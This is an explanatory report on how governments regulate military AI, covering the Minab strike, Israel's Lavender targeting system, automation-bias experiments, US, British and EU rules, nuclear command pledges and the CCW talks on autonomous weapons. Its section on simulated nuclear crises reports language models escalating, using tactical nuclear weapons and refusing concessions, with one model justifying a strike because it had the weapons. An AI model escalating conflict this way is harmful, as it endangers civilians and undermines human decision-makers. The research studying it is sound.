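Cooper's statement may well be true of Minab, which counts against relying on human approval as the main safeguard. If the reporting is right, people checked the school repeatedly over several years and approved it each time, so requiring a human to confirm every target would have changed nothing. A rule that blocked approval until someone had looked at recent images might have saved the children, whether or not AI was involved. But it would have needed staff, and Hegseth had drastically cut the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians.

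### Lavender

In Gaza, by contrast, the software reportedly made the errors. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had marked about 37,000 people as potential targets.

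Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also quotes one of the officers, who spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt like nothing more than "a stamp of approval". According to +972, officers used that time mainly to confirm that the person was male. The magazine also reported that the army approved Lavender for wide use after checking a random sample of several hundred names and finding that it was right about 90% of the time.

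At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, so ten officers could finish the list in less than three working days. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people did not belong on the list. That number is rough, because a sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of more than three percentage points either way, and it is not a count of deaths, since Israel did not attack everyone on the list. The human check would have caught few of these errors, because confirming that someone is a man does very little to separate a militant from a civilian with the same name.

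The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The dispute is therefore mostly about how officers used the tool. The account from six unnamed officers is detailed but not conclusive, and the military has not released records that would show how long its analysts spent on each name.

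If the officers are right, Lavender would still count as decision support in American terms, because a person approved every name. Requiring a minimum review time would not necessarily help. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence, but the reported Lavender checks already lasted 20 seconds.

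### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and the researcher Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. Descriptions of how well the adviser had been tested varied among these participants.

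The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little more, then levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short course on AI could make an officer more prone to automation bias, at least for a while. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake and no commander waiting for a decision.

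In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied a task closer to a targeting decision. In two experiments with 558 people in total, each participant played a drone operator who saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. The participant then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say which it was. A robot gave a randomly chosen answer, and the participant could reconsider before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, participants usually changed their answers. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

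Neither study used a language model, but a medical trial from 2025 did. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and were free to ignore the model.

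The trial with doctors tested diagnosis rather than targeting, and its sample of 44 was small. Still, the doctors were working in their own field and had an average of more than ten minutes per case. Together, the experiments make it likely that some targeting officers would approve bad suggestions they would have rejected on their own. They don't support the stronger claim by Americans for Responsible Innovation that supervision "collapses" under realistic conditions, because most of the doctors' answers were still right and nobody has published a comparable trial with trained targeting staff.

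### Could the software make strikes more accurate?

Defenders of these tools reply that people were making terrible mistakes long before AI. Analysts in Iraq and Afghanistan never watched some of the video their drones recorded, and staff had to copy information by hand between eight or nine systems. Each time, they could mistype a coordinate or miss a warning. A program that puts a clinic, a friendly patrol and a possible target on the same map could prevent some of those errors.

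Minab is the best example for this argument. The school had a website and, according to Air Force Times, was active on social media. Albergotti argues that software could have found it with an ordinary internet search, or by comparing old and new satellite images and noticing the wall. The military has such image-comparison tools, but reviewers normally use them only after someone flags an anomaly, and it isn't clear that anyone did. That is a good reason to run the comparison automatically on every old target. However, CNN later reported that commanders had bypassed a warning, which weakens the case somewhat because they could have bypassed one from an AI too.

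Direct measurements are scarce, and in the best-known ones the software did worse than human analysts. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, such as snow, its accuracy could fall below 30%. AI has improved a great deal since then, and CSIS calls Maven's progress dramatic. CSIS also believes Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigour, but offers no error rates as evidence. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, was more cautious and called current, accurate data "your biggest challenge".

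Software that makes targeting more accurate could still lead to more civilian deaths if it also made strikes much faster. Suppose analysts working by hand strike 100 targets a day and get two of them wrong, an error rate of 2%. If software halves the error rate but lets them strike 1,000 targets a day, they get ten wrong. The error rates are invented, but the tenfold increase is CSIS's estimate of what Maven made possible on the first day in Iran. A faster campaign would end sooner if the list of targets were fixed, as supporters could point out, but Maven produces new lists as damage reports come in.

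To find out which effect is larger, the Pentagon would need to compare mistakes in strikes that used AI with mistakes in strikes that didn't, but it may not have the records. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that image-recognition software had helped find targets for a wave of more than 85 strikes the same night. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had helped select the target in the strike that killed al-Rawi, a spokesperson first said there was no sign of it, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85.

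## Which military uses have governments banned or placed in a top risk tier?

Governments have banned very few military uses of AI. The most widely supported ban reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for humans. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a longer list of banned and high-risk uses in a framework accompanying NSM-25, its national security memorandum on AI. The framework left weapons to Directive 3000.09 but included much of the targeting and intelligence software that the directive does not cover. President Trump rescinded the framework in June 2026.

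### Nine prohibited purposes

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) applied to AI in "national security systems", a legal category including computers used for intelligence and for commanding troops. It prohibited agencies from using AI for nine purposes. They could not use it to "remove a human 'in the loop'" for actions critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. They also could not let it make the final decision on a person's immigration status, or use it to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation "relying solely on biometrics data", such as a face scan.

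All nine bans are use-based rules. An immigration officer could have used a chatbot to summarise an asylum claim, but not to make the final decision to reject it. Like the Pentagon's definitions of weapons, the bans didn't depend on the technology, but they did depend on the agency's purpose. They applied to agencies acting "with the intent or purpose" of doing the forbidden thing, so an agency whose staff gradually stopped checking a program's recommendations might have argued that it never meant to hand over the decision.

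Several entries were also narrower than the word "prohibited" suggests. Two covered only what an agency did "unlawfully", such as suppressing free speech, and so added little to existing law. The ban on inferring people's emotions had an exception for any "lawful and justified reason". Agencies could circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI if they warned the reader. They could also use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill if they tested it rigorously and assigned trained staff to oversee the estimates. That entry was effectively a testing requirement, but a useful one, because commanders rely on such estimates to judge whether an attack is lawful.

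### The high-impact tier

The tier below the bans covered "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Agencies had to presume that some activities met this test, including labelling someone a suspected terrorist, tracking people by their faces in real time for military or police action, and designing sensitive biological materials that could unintentionally become weapons.

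Again, whether a use fell in the tier depended on the task. Asking Claude to tidy up an analyst's paragraph did not, but an officer's reliance on Claude to decide which buildings to consider for a strike probably did, because the exception for weapons did not clearly cover software that only gives advice.

Before starting a high-impact use, an agency had to write an assessment of its purpose, benefits and risks. It had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and it could not proceed if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks. It had to test the system in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Operators needed training in how the system could fail, and the agency needed a way to counter automation bias. After deployment, staff had to keep monitoring the system and needed a channel for reporting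 unsafe or prohibited uses.

These practices would have applied to Maven during the war in Iran if the Pentagon classed it as high-impact, which isn't publicly known. One practice is closely related to the reported cause of the Minab strike. It required agencies to assess, as far as practicable, the quality of the data an AI system used in operation, and a serious check might have found records of a naval base that were about ten years old. But the framework covered only the AI parts of a system, so it would not have applied to a target list that people had compiled by hand.

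An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of the practices for a particular system, but not the nine bans. The officer had to explain in writing why following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights, cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers lasted up to a year and could be renewed. The officer had to tell the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year. These limits were tighter than those in Directive 3000.09, which sets no expiry date for a waiver. However, "unacceptable impediment" is a flexible phrase, and the officer who applied it was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

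Each agency also had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses, including those under waivers, with the risks of each use and what the agency was doing about them. The inventory would have helped the White House spot an agency that was waiving everything, but not uses that an agency had wrongly left out of the tier, because agencies classified their own uses.

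### What became of the framework

Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to end the Biden administration's measures regulating advanced AI models, as Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The framework outlasted that order, since NSM-25 governed AI in national security until its replacement in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The framework had given agencies 180 days to adopt the high-impact practices. That period ended in April 2025, so an administration that wanted fewer such rules became responsible for putting them into effect.

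The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, did not change or mention the framework. The order deals mainly with cyber defence, but it also sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to "covered frontier models", which the National Security Agency identifies through classified tests of their hacking ability. The scheme is a model-based tier without compulsory duties, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

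The framework almost certainly ended three days later, when NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June, rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but officials wrote the framework to carry out NSM-25. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called NSM-25 outdated and said it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

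Commentators disagree about how much this changed. EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns for stricter rules on government AI, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum does not replace the old list of banned or high-impact uses. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz sees more continuity than change because both administrations held commanders responsible for how they use AI. Klare considers the 2026 policy more cautious than Trump's earlier ones because it requires rigorous testing.

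EPIC is right about the lists. NSPM-11 prohibits agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but the surveillance clause adds little to existing law. Holding a commander responsible gives the commander a reason to be careful but, unlike a ban, doesn't specify which uses are prohibited.

The high-impact tier may return. NSPM-11 called for a new policy on AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026. That policy is supposed to match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules are in M-25-21, a White House budget office memo from April 2025. The memo kept a high-impact tier with testing and impact assessments, but it has no list of banned uses. The new policy does not appear to be public. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, which could contain prohibitions.

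### Britain's sliding scale

Britain's Ministry of Defence requires more senior approval for AI projects that carry greater ethical risk. Project teams assess the risks, and a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each major part of the ministry oversees the process. These rules are set out in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024, which applies to the armed forces and the ministry's civilian staff.

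A sliding scale can cover uses that nobody thought to list. For example, a program that decides which field hospital gets blood first is not among the activities the American framework presumed to be high-impact, although it might have met the general definition. A British team should notice that the program's errors could kill people, and so send the project to someone senior. The scale also spares trivial tools in sensitive categories from heavy paperwork.

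Britain's approach gives a project team under pressure a reason to underestimate the risk, since a lower rating makes approval easier. A flat ban removes that incentive. The American high-impact tier had a similar problem, because agencies decided for themselves whether an AI output was "a principal basis" for a decision. Britain's approach works best where officials outside the project can challenge the rating.

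Britain promised in its 2022 Defence AI Strategy that, however it uses AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". It doesn't leave that control to this kind of assessment.

### Four roles in nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications is the network of sensors, computers, radio links and people through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to their nuclear forces. AI could play at least four roles in it. In early warning, it could help decide whether a flash seen by a satellite is a missile launch. In an advisory role, it could summarise the situation for a president and suggest responses. In targeting, it could match warheads to enemy bases and update the plan as mobile launchers move. In launch, it could decide to fire, or send the order without a human decision.

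*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, notes that nuclear-armed states have already built older AI techniques into their nuclear command networks. It warns that modern deep learning would bring larger problems. Early warning is one of the better cases for using more AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, expects that AI could make warning systems faster and better at identifying the kind of attack under way.

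A mistake in early warning can be almost as dangerous as giving a machine the authority to launch. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had fired five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a fault, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. If Petrov had trusted the computer, Soviet leaders would still have had full control over any launch, but they would have been deciding based on a false warning.

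### What the nuclear commitments cover

In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and advice. Earlier that year, the United States, Britain and France made a similar pledge in a joint paper on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

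In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) later quoted these words. A country could keep this promise while relying on AI for warnings, advice and target lists.

In December 2024 Congress put a related principle into the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638 states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm a launch order is genuine and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a President's decision. The section is a statement of policy with no penalty, which is one reason some members of Congress proposed a ban in 2026.

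In the table, "if critical" means that people must stay involved where AI does something critical to informing or carrying out the decision.

| Commitment | Early warning | Advice | Targeting | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | If critical | If critical | If critical | Yes |
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | If critical | If critical | If critical | Yes |
| US framework, 2024 (rescinded in 2026) | If critical | If critical | If critical | Yes |
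| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | No | No | Yes |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Where it is part of the command system | Yes |

None of these commitments bans AI from early warning, advice or targeting. Even the broadest only require people to keep control or stay involved, and none defines how much a person must be able to check. An officer with two minutes to confirm an AI warning still counts as being in the loop, much as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

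The launch ban is the clearest, partly because governments give up so little by accepting it. Probably no nuclear power wants a computer to start a war without its leaders. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a 1980s system that could send launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership, but by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to take the final step. Governments would give up more by limiting AI for warning and advice, because they want to use it there.

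### The UN vote

In 2025, Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. It "demands" human control and oversight of the command systems until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons, and urges nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on using them. The resolution is not legally binding.

The Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. They include six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, all except China, India and Pakistan.

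France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered also for Britain and the United States, objected that the resolution did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. It also repeated the three countries' own commitment to human control of all actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. The Trump administration was in office by then, so the broader American promise remained in place after the change of president, at least until October 2025. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons.

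The objection has some merit. The resolution mentions benefits for disarmament and reducing nuclear risks, but not better early warning. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but had similar doubts, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The Swiss delegate thought the text could have said more about how AI might help prevent nuclear war, and that one paragraph confused ordinary computer faults with problems specific to AI. Egypt, by contrast, supported the resolution but regretted that Mexico had given up much of the original text to win over nuclear states, which then rejected it anyway.

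Still, missing benefits seem a weak reason to vote against a principle that all three countries say they follow. They may also have disliked that the resolution asks nuclear states to explain how they put human control into practice and places the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to "a global governance regime". That concern would apply to the nuclear text too, although the joint statement did not raise it.

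### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

General-purpose models could most easily enter nuclear command as advisers, because an officer can ask one for options without connecting it to a weapon. Researchers have tested how such models behave in simulated crises, but usually with the models making the decisions rather than advising a person.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Each day, the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack, or no conflict. Most escalated even when there was no initial conflict, and all five showed sudden escalations that were hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were rare. The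 most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, and the reason it generated for one nuclear strike was that it had the weapons and might as well use them.

That model is weak evidence about the products a defence ministry would buy, and the others are now several generations old. The same model also controlled every country in a given game, so flaws in its behaviour could reinforce themselves. The study had no human players for comparison, so it could not show whether the models were worse than people.

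Max Lamparth and colleagues did include people in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had OpenAI models simulate teams facing the same choices. The humans and the models made many of the same broad decisions, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted markedly when the scenario changed. The simulated team discussions also contained little real disagreement, which matters because an adviser's job includes challenging a consensus. The crisis was conventional rather than nuclear, so the study is only indirect evidence about nuclear decisions.

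Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders of nuclear powers, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (a smaller one intended for the battlefield). Full-scale nuclear attacks on an enemy's homeland were rare. No model surrendered or made real concessions, even when it was losing badly. Nuclear threats provoked further escalation more often than they made the other side back down.

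The 95% figure depends heavily on the game's rules, so it is less alarming than it sounds. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive in games with a deadline, since a side that was behind had nothing to gain by waiting. The game also included accidents that could make an action more violent than the model had chosen. Twenty-one games are a small sample, and the models may have treated the crisis as a strategy game. People seem to behave differently, though. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined American wargames from the Cold War and found that the players, who included senior officials, were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in games.

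These studies are a good reason not to let a language model make nuclear decisions, which governments already say they won't do. They are weaker evidence about AI advice, because none of them tested a model advising a leader who could ignore it. A better test would give teams of experienced officials AI advice during a simulated crisis, plant errors in some of it, and measure how often the teams noticed. The trial with doctors in Pakistan had a similar design, though a president facing a missile warning might have far less time than the doctors did.

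## How do Europe and international talks separate military AI from general AI rules?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts civilian AI into tiers by risk but does not apply to AI used only for war, defence or national security. Diplomats have discussed international limits on AI weapons separately, in Geneva, since 2014. Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs.

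### The exclusion in Article 2(3)

The AI Act bans a few practices, including most uses of AI to read employees' emotions at work. It allows a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control, but requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Chatbot providers must make sure people are told that they are talking to a machine, and most other software has no new duties. The most capable general-purpose models have separate rules.

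Article 2(3) removes an AI system from all these tiers if people sell or use it "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so it also covers a private contractor that analyses drone video for an army.

Many products have both military and civilian uses. Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, covers them. Recitals create no duties by themselves, but judges use them to interpret the articles.

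### One program, two customers

If a company makes a program that matches faces on video to a list of wanted people, the duties of the company and its customers depend on who buys the program and why.

| Who gets the program | The company's duties | The user's duties |
|---|---|---|
| An army only | None | None |
| A police force only | Full | Full |
| Both | Full | Full for the police, none for the army |
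| An army, which later lends it to the police | None at the time of sale | The police must make sure it complies |

The Act bans the police from matching faces on live video in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or stopping a terrorist attack, and a judge or independent authority normally has to approve each use. Searching recorded video for faces is a high-risk use, so the company must document how accurate the program is, and two people must separately confirm a match before the police act on it, unless EU or national law treats that check as disproportionate. These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying many of them until as late as December 2027.

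The army could run the same program on video from a war zone and use the matches to decide whom to attack. The AI Act would not require anyone to check the matches. The law of war would still require the army to verify its targets, but it does not specify how many people must look at a match or how accurate the software must be.

The army benefits when it shares a product with the police, because the company has already had to test and document it. But a company that finds these requirements too expensive can sell a separate military version that is exempt from them.

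National security is harder to define than an army. French soldiers have patrolled railway stations against terrorism since 2015. If they used the face-matching program there, France could call the purpose national security, which the Act excludes, or public security, which recital 24 treats as covered. In a 2020 case on phone and internet records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government can't escape EU law just by stating that a measure protects national security. The ruling may limit the Act's exclusion less than it seems to, because it concerned duties that governments had placed on private telecoms companies, and Article 2(3) excludes national security work by private companies too.

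### Why Europe left armies out

The EU AI Act excludes military and national security uses mainly because the EU has limited power over its members' armies and intelligence agencies. Under the EU's treaties, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and governments make common defence policy mostly by unanimous agreement. Recital 24 of the Act adds that public international law is the "more appropriate" framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

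There is also a practical argument for keeping military AI out of the AI Act. The Act is largely a product-safety law, with conformity checks before sale and a public register of many high-risk systems, and militaries could hardly list a missile's targeting software there.

Critics reply that the gravest uses end up with the fewest rules. The AI Act places more duties on a company that uses AI to shortlist job applicants than on an army that uses it to pick out people to bomb. The law of war fills part of this gap. A treaty also requires many countries to check whether a new weapon would be legal, but only a minority are known to do this regularly, and a government may decide that software that only recommends targets is not a weapon.

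The criticism is stronger for national security than for defence. An intelligence agency may use AI on residents of its own country in peacetime, when the law of war does not apply. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and other campaign groups opposed a blanket exclusion for this reason and wanted governments to justify exceptions case by case.

The EU also restricts one kind of weapon by refusing to fund it. The European Defence Fund, which has a budget of about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, can't support lethal autonomous weapons that attack people without the possibility of meaningful human control over the choice of target. Defensive countermeasures are exempt. The rule constrains companies that want EU money, but a member state can still build such a weapon with its own funds.

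### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, is separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024. Britain, the United States, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign.

The convention treats defence and national security differently. Article 3 excludes national defence completely, in line with the organisation's 1949 founding statute, which excludes defence from its work. A country is "not required" to apply the convention to its national security activities, on the understanding that they still respect international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions.

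That condition adds few new duties, since human rights law applies anyway, but it makes it harder for a government to argue that the exclusion left its spies free of all limits. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found, without needing any treaty on AI, that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. However, people can bring such a case only after the surveillance has started and they have found out about it.

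### Two tiers for autonomous weapons

Unlike the AI Act, the CCW applies directly to weapons, through separate protocols that each cover one type. A narrow protocol from 1995 prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but lets armies use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. Governments agreed on it before any army had used blinding lasers widely.

Many governments want two-tier rules for autonomous weapons. One tier would ban weapons that can't comply with the law of war, which requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions to protect them. The other would allow all other autonomous weapons but restrict where, for how long and against what an army could use them. In 2022 seven European countries, including France and Germany, proposed a version that would outlaw weapons operating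 completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

The weakness of this approach is that the upper tier may cover almost no weapons. The law of war already prohibits weapons that can't be used lawfully, and armies are unlikely to admit owning one. Defenders can answer that writing the ban down would force governments to test their weapons against it. Even so, most of the practical effect would have to come from the lower tier.

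The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, would ban more. Under the position it adopted in 2021, the upper tier would contain two classes of weapon:

- those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- those designed or used to attack people.

UN human rights chief Volker Türk called for much the same two bans in November 2026, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

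For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Armies could use these weapons only for a limited time, within a limited area and where no civilians are present, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

The two versions differ most over a drone that searches a trench for soldiers. Under the European proposal, it might be legal if it could tell soldiers from civilians and from soldiers trying to surrender. The ICRC would ban the drone no matter how well it made these distinctions, partly because the ICRC objects on ethical grounds to letting a machine decide to kill someone. A drone that hunts radars at sea could fall in the lower tier in both versions.

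The ICRC's ban is easier to apply, because an inspector could check what the drone attacks without measuring how well it recognises surrender. It would also restrict armies more, because infantry are among the most common targets in war. A country short of troops, such as Ukraine, may not want to give up a weapon that its enemy keeps.

### The negotiating text

The chair of the CCW's expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, spent three years turning these ideas into a "rolling text" that changed after each round of talks. The May 2025 version described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without an operator intervening in those steps. This description is close to the Pentagon's definition.

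The 2025 text followed the two-tier approach. It would have ruled out weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause needless suffering or otherwise can't be used lawfully. For other weapons, it called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could be achieved through limits on targets, duration, area and scale. The Pentagon's standard requires only judgment, while "control" suggests that someone can still influence the weapon after launch.

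*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the chair was still revising the text in January 2026, when he presented changes to governments outside the treaty and to campaign groups. By September, American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). The group still adopted a final report on 4 September. A United Nations transcript describes the agreement as covering elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so governments had agreed on possible contents without deciding whether they would be binding. Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, called the report heavily watered down.

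### Who wants a treaty?

The United States once supported a modest version of the two tiers. In 2023 it and six allies, including Britain and Japan, proposed draft articles that would ban autonomous weapons that can't comply with existing law and regulate others, without creating a new treaty. It voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but against one in 2025. At the 2026 conference it favoured voluntary norms, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

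Russia argues that existing law already governs these weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against countries' defence interests. Existing law does apply, and an autonomous weapon that kills civilians indiscriminately is already illegal. But the law doesn't specify how much an operator must understand about a weapon before launching it, and most governments at the conference wanted rules of that kind.

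China's position is less strict than it sounds. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. It listed five features of an unacceptable weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point, nobody can stop it after launch, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn by itself to exceed what people expected. Hardly any military would want a weapon with all five. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, as the proposal seems to mean, adding an off switch would exempt it.

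India considers a binding treaty premature and voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution. It prefers to keep the subject in the CCW, where every member has a veto.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising the Guardian's reporting, adds that a coalition of 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate in October. Britain did not join them.

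Estimates of wider support vary with what people count. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Edwards that 130 countries support a binding treaty. Midway through the November conference, the group counted 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and Jurist describes even those as "supporting or open to" negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject on 29 October. That vote shows broad concern, but a government can support a resolution without promising to sign a treaty.

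### What the November 2026 conference decided

At their seventh review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November, the CCW's 128 members decided that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. They could have opened treaty negotiations instead. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding until the drafting ends.

On the first day of the conference, Russia held up the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Members then argued over a plan from Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold, but the CCW works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision.

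The table shows how the wording changed, starting with the old mandate from 2023, which United Nations (2025) quotes.

| Text | What the group would do | Would the result be binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate of 2023 | "Consider and formulate" elements of an instrument | Undecided |
| Peru's plan, October 2026 | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 | Yes |
| Draft at about 2 a.m. on 21 November | "Negotiate" an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Undecided |
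| Final decision, before 5 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument by 2028 | Undecided |

Supporters of a treaty had already given up the promise of a binding result by the time of the 2 a.m. draft, but Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because those words described the two tiers. Without them, the group has no instruction to ban or restrict anything. It could still do so using the elements agreed in September, but any member can now argue that voluntary guidelines would fulfil the mandate.

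The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the decision a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The decision does move the talks forward, because the group's task has grown from listing possible elements to drafting a whole instrument. But this is a small gain after 12 years of talks, and the countries that blocked a treaty in November can block one again in 2028. The Associated Press quoted the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who welcomed the result but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

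Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, where no one country would have a veto, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. But the main military powers might stay out, as the United States, Russia, China and India did with the landmine treaty. That treaty still led many armies to destroy their stockpiles. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left it because of the threat from Russia, so even a clear ban with wide support can lose members when a neighbour that never joined becomes dangerous.

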